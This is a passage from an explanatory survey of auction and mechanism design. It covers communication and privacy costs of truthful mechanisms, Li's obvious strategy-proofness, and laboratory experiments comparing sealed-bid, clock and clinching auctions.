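Researchers have found smaller gaps between ex post mechanisms and procedures that ignore incentives. In *Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Nontruthful Algorithms for Combinatorial Auctions*, first presented in 2020, Assadi and colleagues proved that an ex post mechanism for two bidders with XOS values needs exponential communication to guarantee more than about 74.6 percent of the best total value. A procedure that ignores incentives guarantees 75 percent with far less communication. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions*, by Ron, Thomas and colleagues (2024), extended this to three bidders, each of whom either wants one particular bundle or never values a combination at more than the sum of its parts. A deterministic ex post mechanism needs exponential communication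 to guarantee 36.6 percent of the best total value, while a procedure that ignores incentives guarantees half with far less.

Qiu also shows that, with two bidders, a randomized dominant-strategy mechanism with polynomial communication can guarantee about 61.8 percent of the highest possible total value if an extra good is never worth more to a bidder who already has more goods. Giving the goods out at random guarantees only half. Qiu's mechanism gives out some of the goods at random and asks both bidders how much each remaining good would add to the value of what they have. The bidder who reports the higher value for a good may buy it at the other's reported value, and each bidder then buys the set they like best from the goods open to them. The auction alone does badly when goods duplicate each other, because a bidder may win the right to buy several and want only one, but giving goods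 out at random does well in those cases.

### What the auctioneer and the bidders learn

A truthful direct mechanism also requires participants to report their full valuations to the auctioneer. This can hurt them even if the auctioneer computes the right outcome. Gao and Tang cite a description of bidders for oil leases who must later negotiate with drilling contractors and rig owners, and don't want them to know how much the lease is worth. Auctioneers may also prefer not to know bidders' valuations. A spectrum auction in New Zealand revealed that a winner had paid far less than it was willing to pay, and the government faced public criticism.

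Gao and Tang study procedures in which the auctioneer questions bidders one at a time and each bidder learns only from their own conversation and result. One procedure dominates another in privacy if it produces the same outcomes and payments, reveals no more to the auctioneer or any bidder, and reveals less to at least one of them. A procedure is on the privacy frontier if no other dominates it.

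The sealed-bid and descending (Dutch) versions of the pay-your-bid auction are both on the frontier. Suppose the three bidders with values of 10, 7 and 4 bid two-thirds of their values. If the bids are sealed, the auctioneer learns all three, while bidders 2 and 3 learn only that somebody bid more than they did. In the descending auction, bidder 1 takes the painting at about 6.67. The auctioneer never learns what the others would have bid, but the losers learn exactly what the winner paid.

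The auctioneer can't minimize both what he learns about the bidders and what they learn about each other. To learn as little as possible, he must stop asking a bidder questions once her answers no longer matter. Whether they matter depends on what the other bidders have said, so a bidder who notices that the questions have stopped learns something about her rivals. Gao and Tang prove that under a general condition on the rule, either the auctioneer must learn something about a bidder that doesn't affect the outcome, or that bidder must learn more about the others than she could infer from the outcome.

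The sealed second-price auction is not on the frontier, because an ascending auction dominates it. The ascending auction ends before the winner shows the auctioneer how high she would have gone, and the bidders learn the same things in both auctions. The winner, bidder 1, learns from the price that the next-highest value is 7, and the losers learn that the winner's value is higher than theirs. The two auctions are equivalent under the usual notions.

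An ascending auction can also reveal less to the auctioneer if bidders join it one at a time, as Andreas Haupt and Zoë Hitzig proposed. Suppose bidders 1 and 2 compete first, bidder 2 leaves at 7, and bidder 3's value is 4. The auctioneer asks bidder 3 whether she would pay more than 7, and she says no. He learns that her value is at most 7, but not that it is 4. Bidder 3, however, can infer from the question that the first two bidders had values of at least 7. In the ordinary ascending auction, she would have dropped out at 4 and learned only that the winner's value was higher.

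Gao and Tang exclude cryptography and trusted third parties, though either might conceal more information. They argue that such tools cost money and require bidders to trust them, so a designer should first know what plain questions can achieve. They also let the designer decide whether it matters more what rivals learn or what the seller learns. Firms bidding for a one-off procurement contract may worry most about rivals learning how advanced their technology is, while bidders in repeated sales may worry more that the seller will use their bids to set later reserve prices.

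### What a seller learns from her own sales

A seller who doesn't know how buyers' values are distributed might want a procedure that reveals those values. A posted price reveals little. If she offers lamps at 6 and half of the visitors buy, she learns that half of them value a lamp at 6 or more, but not whether those buyers would have paid 9. If she used the equivalent truthful direct mechanism instead, she would make the same sales and learn every visitor's value.

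Feng and Liu (2026), in *Stable Mechanisms*, prove a version of the revelation principle that preserves both the outcomes and what the designer can infer about the distribution of types. They represent any mechanism as a direct one with a filter, in which participants truthfully report their types to an imaginary clerk, who passes on only a less precise version. With the posted price, each buyer tells the clerk her value, and the clerk tells the seller only whether it is at least 6. The construction is meant only for analysing mechanisms.

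Feng and Liu use it to ask which mechanisms a seller would have no reason to abandon. They call a mechanism stable if it is the best one under some distribution of values that fits the data it generates. A mechanism that reveals little meets this condition easily. Suppose half the buyers have values spread evenly between 4 and 5, and the other half between 9 and 10. At a price of 6, the seller earns 3 per visitor on average. Her data also fit a distribution in which half the buyers value a lamp at exactly 6 and the rest at nothing, and under that distribution 6 would be the best price.

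They therefore add a stricter test, under which the mechanism must also survive any sufficiently small leak of true information about the distribution. The price of 6 fails, because if the seller learned that nobody has a value between 6 and 7, she would see that she could charge 7 without losing sales. A posted price passes if and only if no small change in either direction would increase revenue. In this example, 9 passes, and so does 4, because a slightly higher price would lose more in sales than it would gain. The seller earns 4 per visitor at a price of 4 and 4.50 at a price of 9, but she could stay at 4 indefinitely without seeing evidence that 9 would be better.

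If revenue has a single peak as the price varies, the only posted prices that pass are the ones that would be best if the seller knew the distribution. Feng and Liu don't model how the seller would learn over time, and assume that she already knows the long-run pattern of responses and the buyers' strategies. Assuming that she knows the strategies is easier to defend when buyers have a dominant strategy or are in an ex post equilibrium, because she then doesn't need to know their beliefs.

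## What people do in auctions with each kind of promise

A designer who relies on dominant strategies assumes that people play them, but in laboratory auctions they often don't. Kagel, Harstad and Levin (1987) ran sealed second-price auctions and rising clock auctions with subjects who knew what the prize was worth to them. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy in both formats. Bidders in the clock auction settled on it almost at once, while those in the sealed auction kept bidding above their values.

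In a second-price auction, overbidding hurts a bidder only when the highest rival bid falls between her value and her own bid. Otherwise she either loses, as she would have anyway, or wins at a profit, so she seldom learns from experience to stop overbidding.

The 1987 evidence was limited. Li (2017) points out in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* that it compared only two groups of bidders in each format, and that auctions played by the same people are not independent observations. Li repeated the comparison on a larger scale and proposed a theory of why the clock format helps.

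### Obvious strategy-proofness

Dominance compares two plans against the same behaviour by rivals, one case at a time. Li's stricter standard drops the case-by-case matching. Take any point where the recommended strategy and some alternative first call for different moves. The recommended strategy is obviously dominant if its worst possible result from there is at least as good as the best possible result of the alternative:

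$$\min_{x_{-i}} u_i(t_i;\, s_i(t_i),\, x_{-i}) \;\ge\; \max_{x_{-i}} u_i(t_i;\, x_i,\, x_{-i})$$

Both sides of the comparison cover everything the others might do that is consistent with reaching that point. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has an obviously dominant strategy.

The rising clock auction passes this test. Suppose the painting is worth 10 to bidder 1 and the price is 6. Leaving gives her 0. If she stays and plans to leave at 10, her worst outcome is also 0. When the price reaches 10, leaving gives her 0, and staying gives her at most 0, because the best she can do is win at 10.

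Truthful bidding in a sealed second-price auction is dominant but not obviously dominant. If a painting is worth 10 to a bidder, a bid of 11 might win it for nothing, a payoff of 10, while a bid of 10 might lose, a payoff of 0. A bid of 10 would also have won whenever a bid of 11 won for nothing, but seeing this requires comparing the two bids against the same rival bids. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person who knows the possible results of each plan, but can't match them case by case, would still recognise it as dominant.

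Li's second theorem assumes that the seller can promise each bidder only what that bidder can check. The rules a seller can carry out under such promises are the same ones that have an obviously strategy-proof mechanism. In a sealed second-price auction, the seller could tell a winner who bid 10 that the next bid was 9.99, and a bidder who suspects this has a reason to bid less. In a clock auction, the seller could invent rivals to keep the price rising, but a bidder who values the item at 10 would still do best to stay in until the price reaches 10.

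### Li's experiments

In 2015 Li recruited 144 students at Ohio State University and put them in fixed groups of four. Half the groups played ten sealed second-price auctions, and the other half played ten rising clock auctions. The prize was worth between $10 and $130 to each bidder, and the values within a group were close together. Each group then played ten more auctions with an unfamiliar rule, under which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to $3 and pay that bid plus the random amount.

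If everybody is honest, the second-highest bid equals the second-highest value. The table gives the average gap between them.

| Auction | Rounds | Sealed bids | Rising clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| With the random amount | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| With the random amount | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

The average error in the standard sealed auction was larger than the roughly $4 that an honest winner would expect to make. The clock also had an advantage in the unfamiliar auctions, which suggests that the advantage did not come only from bidders being used to rising prices.

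Li also tested a procedure without payments, in which four people received one of four cash prizes each, in a random order of priority. When people took turns picking from the prizes that were left, 7 percent of games ended differently than they would have under honest play. When everyone submitted a ranking in advance and a computer picked for them, 36 percent did, although the only sensible ranking was from the largest prize to the smallest. Li later repeated the test with 404 new subjects, who each played once for stakes twelve times as high, and the rates were 8 and 40 percent.

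### How much of this is obviousness?

In a clock auction, unlike a sealed one, bidders watch the price climb, decide as it climbs, and, in Li's version, see how many rivals remain. Only deciding as the price climbs makes honesty obviously dominant. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) tested these differences separately in Berlin, using Li's instructions and random draws, with about 70 subjects in each format.

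Their main addition was a passive clock. Bidders submitted sealed bids, then watched a clock rise and drop each of them out at the price they had written down. This is strategically equivalent to a sealed second-price auction, so truthful bidding is dominant but not obviously dominant. The table breaks down the total improvement from one of Li's two formats to the other, measured by how far losing bids were from values after the first three rounds.

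| Change in the auction | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|
| Show the sealed bids on a rising clock afterwards | About half |
| Let bidders decide while the clock rises | 12 percent, not statistically significant |
| Show bidders when rivals leave | Almost 40 percent |

The step that makes honesty obviously dominant thus contributed the least. Information about when other bidders dropped out contributed far more, although it is of no use to a bidder with private values. In the sealed format, bidders at first bid too low and then learned to overbid, until about 40 percent of bids were more than €1 above value. Merely watching the clock after bidding largely prevented this overbidding.

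In the first round, bidders in the live clock auctions made much smaller errors than the others, which fits the obviousness explanation better. But the gap mostly closed within two rounds, and there was no such early advantage in the unfamiliar auctions, so it may have come from familiarity.

Kagel and Levin (2006), in *Implementing Efficient Multi-Object Auction Institutions*, had reached a similar view from a small trial. Thirteen subjects played a clock auction that hid rivals' departures but stopped as soon as only one bidder was left. They overbid at first but had almost stopped overbidding by the last 15 of 37 auctions. Kagel and Levin credit the stopping rule. A bidder who is still in at 11, for a painting worth 10, knows that winning now means losing money, whereas a sealed bid of 11 may well win at a price of 7. They also cite a 2000 experiment by Ronald Harstad, in which bidders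 went down a printed list of prices and marked each one as acceptable or not. These bidders faced the same yes-or-no questions as in a clock auction but got no feedback between them. Their bids varied widely and were below their values on average.

### Several units

The two promises can differ when several identical units are for sale. In Ausubel's clinching auction, a bidder wins each unit at the current price as soon as rivals no longer want enough to take it. Sincere bidding is a dominant strategy if bidders get no information about one another's demands during the auction, but only an ex post equilibrium if they get any.

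Neither version is obviously strategy-proof for a bidder who wants two units. Suppose two units are for sale, and she values the first at 10 and the second at 6. If she cuts her demand to one unit at a price of 1, she might get that unit almost at once, for a profit of about 9. If she keeps asking for two, she might end up with none. In the single-item clock, a bidder who leaves early always gets a payoff of 0, but here she can give up one unit and keep bidding for the other.

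This limit is general. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) restates the result that no obviously strategy-proof mechanism always finds the best allocation of several goods, even if each bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of their values for the goods in it. In that case, a separate sealed second-price auction for each good finds the best allocation in dominant strategies. Li notes that a seller using an obviously strategy-proof mechanism can still achieve at least half of the highest possible expected total value when goods are substitutes and bidders' types are independent.

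Kagel and Levin compared a sealed-bid multi-unit Vickrey auction with two clinching auctions, one that told bidders when rivals dropped out and one that did not. Theory predicts sincere bidding in all three. Four bidders, regrouped after every auction, competed for two or three units, and each wanted up to two. Values ranged from $0 to $7.50. Each subject played 36 auctions, except for half of the 16 subjects in the version that reported dropouts, who had to leave before the last 12.

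The table shows the share of bids in the first and last 12 auctions that were sincere, to within half a price step in the sealed auction and one step in the clock auctions. It leaves out units that a bidder won, because a clock auction doesn't show how high the winner would have gone.

| Auction | Promise | Higher-valued unit, first 12 | Higher-valued unit, last 12 | Lower-valued unit, first 12 | Lower-valued unit, last 12 |
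|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed Vickrey | Dominant | 17.5% | 23.3% | 16.7% | 20.5% |
| Clinching, rivals hidden | Dominant | 43.0% | 57.1% | 45.1% | 51.0% |
| Clinching, rivals visible | Ex post equilibrium | 82.8% | 78.3% | 76.1% | 55.6% |

Bidding was closest to sincere in the auction with the weakest guarantee, by a wide margin at the start. That auction also allocated the units best, with winners' values adding up to between 98.3 and 98.8 percent of the highest possible total, compared with 95.0 to 96.9 percent in the sealed auction and 95.7 to 97.4 percent in the clock auction that hid rivals. These gaps are larger than they look, because bidding at random without ever exceeding one's value would already give about 92 percent.

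Bidders overbid in the sealed auction. With two units for sale, they earned about $1.50 less per auction than they would have by bidding sincerely, and with three units, $2.70 less. Most of that money went to the seller. But bidders still made an average of $23.90 over the session, and Kagel and Levin think the occasional losses were too weak a signal to change anyone's habits.

In the clock auction that hid rivals, bidders at first tended to bid too low, but this depended on how the auction was described. In an earlier experiment against computerised rivals, Kagel, Kinross and Levin explained the same auction in two ways, keeping the rules and the dominant strategy identical. When the instructions used the language of sealed bids, 47 percent of bids were more than 25 cents too high and 17 percent were too low. When the instructions described "clinching" units, 19 percent were too high and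 34 percent too low.

The result has some weaknesses. The visible clinching auction had only one session, and Kagel and Levin treat each subject as an independent observation even though the subjects played against one another. They reply that the experiment with computerised rivals, which avoids this problem, had similar results. The visible clock's lead over the hidden one also shrank, and by the last 12 auctions it was no longer statistically significant for either unit, partly because fewer subjects remained and partly because bidders improved in the hidden clock auction and got worse on their second unit in the visible one.

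Other comparisons also find less overbidding in Ausubel's auction, but their results on efficiency are less clear. Manelli, Sefton and Wilner, in *Multi-Unit Auctions*, found less overbidding in Ausubel's auction than in the sealed one, but also some loss of efficiency. Their experiment included both private values and values with a common component. Kagel and Levin report that efficiency in the private-value part was the same in both formats. They suspect that the design, with only six possible values and far fewer auctions, was too coarse to reveal a difference.

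A similar contrast appears when bidders can bid on packages of different goods. *Multi-object auctions with package bidding* compares a sealed Vickrey auction with iBEA, the ascending version that Parkes and Ungar designed to reach the VCG payments in an ex post equilibrium. The ascending auction gave higher efficiency and bidder profits but lower revenue. Most bidders in the sealed auction underbid or bid truthfully, so overbidding is not universal in sealed Vickrey auctions.

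### Pairs who keep meeting

Strangers who meet once have little opportunity to reward or punish each other. *Bidding Behavior in Multi–Unit Auctions* (Engelmann and Grimm, 2007) used fixed pairs of bidders instead, which made the loophole in the ex post promise more likely to matter. Each pair competed in ten auctions, with two units for sale in each. Each bidder valued both units equally, at a random whole number up to 100. Ten pairs played each auction format.

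| | Sealed Vickrey | Ausubel, rivals visible |
|---|---|---|
| Higher bid exactly equal to value | 29.5% | 53.0% |
| Higher bid above value by more than 1 | 39.5% | 11.0% |
| Share of best total value, auctions 1–5 | 92.4% | 91.4% |
| Share of best total value, auctions 6–10 | 94.2% | 99.6% |
| Seller's revenue, compared with honest bidding | 95.6% | 84.7% |

The figures for Ausubel's auction include only the bids revealed when someone dropped out, so the bids in the two formats are not fully comparable. The difference in efficiency between these formats was also not statistically significant, even in the second half.

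In the early auctions, some bidders gave up units so that others would do the same. Suppose two units are for sale, each worth 60 to A and 40 to B. If both bid honestly, A wins both units at 40 each and makes a profit of 40, while B makes nothing. If A instead gives up one unit as soon as the clock starts, B gets that unit free. If B then gives up the other, A gets it free and makes 60, while B makes 40.

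But B already has his unit when it is his turn to be generous. He is then in an ordinary clock auction for the remaining unit, where his dominant strategy is to stay in until the price reaches 40. If he does, A pays 40 and makes only 20, so her offer costs her 20.

Several bidders tried it anyway, apparently hoping that their partner would repay them in a later auction. Such attempts in the first few rounds earned five of the ten pairs more than honest bidding would have. But most attempts failed and bidders gave them up, which is why efficiency rose sharply in the second half.

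The same kind of bidder did better under rules that rewarded the signal, so people in the laboratory do react to one another's moves when it is profitable. Engelmann and Grimm also ran a rising-price auction in which both units sell at the final price. If both bidders immediately drop to one unit, each gets a unit for nothing, and neither gains by backing out. Three of the ten pairs did this in almost every auction, and the seller earned 69 percent of what honest bidding would have brought. In the sealed-bid version, where bidders cannot signal, the seller earned 107 percent.

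### Making honesty visible

If people fail to see a dominant strategy, a designer might show it to them without changing the rules. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, explains the passive clock's success this way. Suppose a painting is worth 9.50 to a bidder, bids are whole numbers, and nobody wins a tie. Her best bid is 10. To see that 10 beats 15, she must think through five possible rival bids, from 10 to 14. To see that 10 beats 11, she needs to consider only a rival bid of 10, against which a bid of 11 wins and she loses 0.50. For every other bid, a single rival bid is also enough to show that the neighbouring bid closer to 10 is better, so a chain of easy comparisons leads to the dominant bid from any starting point. A clock presents these comparisons one at a time, whether or not she can still act on them.

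Zhang argues that a strategy can be plainly best without being obviously dominant. In a small game, two players each pick a number from 0 to 5 and receive that number plus ten times the other's. Picking 5 is best whatever the other player does, but it is not obviously dominant, because it might yield only 5 while picking 0 might yield 50. Li had noted the opposite limitation, that a multiple-choice mathematics quiz always has an obviously dominant strategy, however hard the questions are.

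The passive clock results are not conclusive evidence for Zhang's theory, as Zhang acknowledges, because bidders who watch the clock also learn from seeing their bids play out. The theory also does not explain why seeing rivals leave helps so much, or why people overbid rather than underbid.

Zhang also reviews attempts to get the same effect by other means. Their results are mixed:

- Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2023) described the second-price auction as a menu. The other bids set your price, and you get the item if your own bid is above it. This is close to the proof that honesty is dominant, but it did not make bidders more honest. A description of the same kind did help when people voted and the median vote won.
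- Bó and Hakimov (2024) replaced ranked lists with repeated choices. Each person picks an object from a menu, and picks again if somebody with a stronger claim takes it. In a procedure where people can trade their claims, honest play rose from 35 to 55 percent under one set of priorities and from 56 to 67 percent under another. When people simply chose in order of priority, it rose only from 72 to 75 percent.
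- Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2026) tested an obviously strategy-proof way to ration a good, which asks each person step by step whether to stop or move on by one unit. More of the individual choices were right, but mistakes piled up over the steps, and the final division was correct no more often than when people just reported what they wanted.

People were also more honest under the weaker promise in the trading procedure. Honesty is a dominant strategy when they submit ranked lists. When they instead pick repeatedly from menus, one person's choice can change the menus that others see, and Bó and Hakimov guarantee only a form of ex post equilibrium.

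Exact honesty may be too strict a measure of success, because many false reports are harmless under a dominant-strategy rule. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) reports an experiment in which parents ranked schools under three assignment rules, with 108 parents for each rule. Honesty is a dominant strategy under only one of them, yet 26 percent of parents were fully truthful under that rule, compared with 29 and 23 percent under the other two. The parents had not misunderstood the rules, and significantly fewer of the false reports under the dominant-strategy rule changed the result.

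The same difficulty arises outside auctions. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) compares the gap between people's behavior in sealed and rising auctions to the Monty Hall problem. In that problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and most people refuse to switch although switching raises their chance of winning. In both cases, people must work out what follows from events that haven't happened yet or that they can't see.

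### Does the weaker promise cost anything?

Kagel and Levin conclude that a transparent mechanism with a weaker guarantee can get closer to the designer's goal than an opaque one with a stronger guarantee. The effects of transparency and the weaker guarantee are hard to separate in Ausubel's auction, because the news about rivals that helps bidders see what to do also lets rivals react. In single-item clock auctions, bidders who see rivals leave still have a dominant strategy, and experiments found that seeing this brought bids much closer to values. The visible clinching auction therefore probably did well because of the information and despite the weaker guarantee.

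The guarantee of dominance may still matter. It protects a bidder against rivals who make their bids depend on hers, and most of these experiments had hardly any such rivals. Kagel and Levin's subjects met new opponents after every auction and could not know who would reward an early reduction in demand. Their computerised rivals always bid their values, and the subjects knew it. Against rivals who bid their values, an ex post equilibrium strategy is as safe as a dominant one, so an experiment of this kind can't detect what dominance adds.

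Engelmann and Grimm's experiment with pairs of bidders comes closer to a real test. In the first five auctions, bidders made offers that the sealed format would have ruled out. Efficiency was about the same as in the sealed auction while they did this, and much higher after they stopped. But two students playing ten auctions are a mild threat compared with a seller's accomplice or firms that meet at every sale and can afford to punish one another.

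The sealed Vickrey auction makes a stronger promise, which holds against any rival, but a bidder benefits from it only by bidding her value. In Kagel and Levin's experiment, more than three-quarters of the losing bids differed from the bidder's value. None of these experiments included a rival programmed to punish honest bidding, the case where the stronger promise would matter most.
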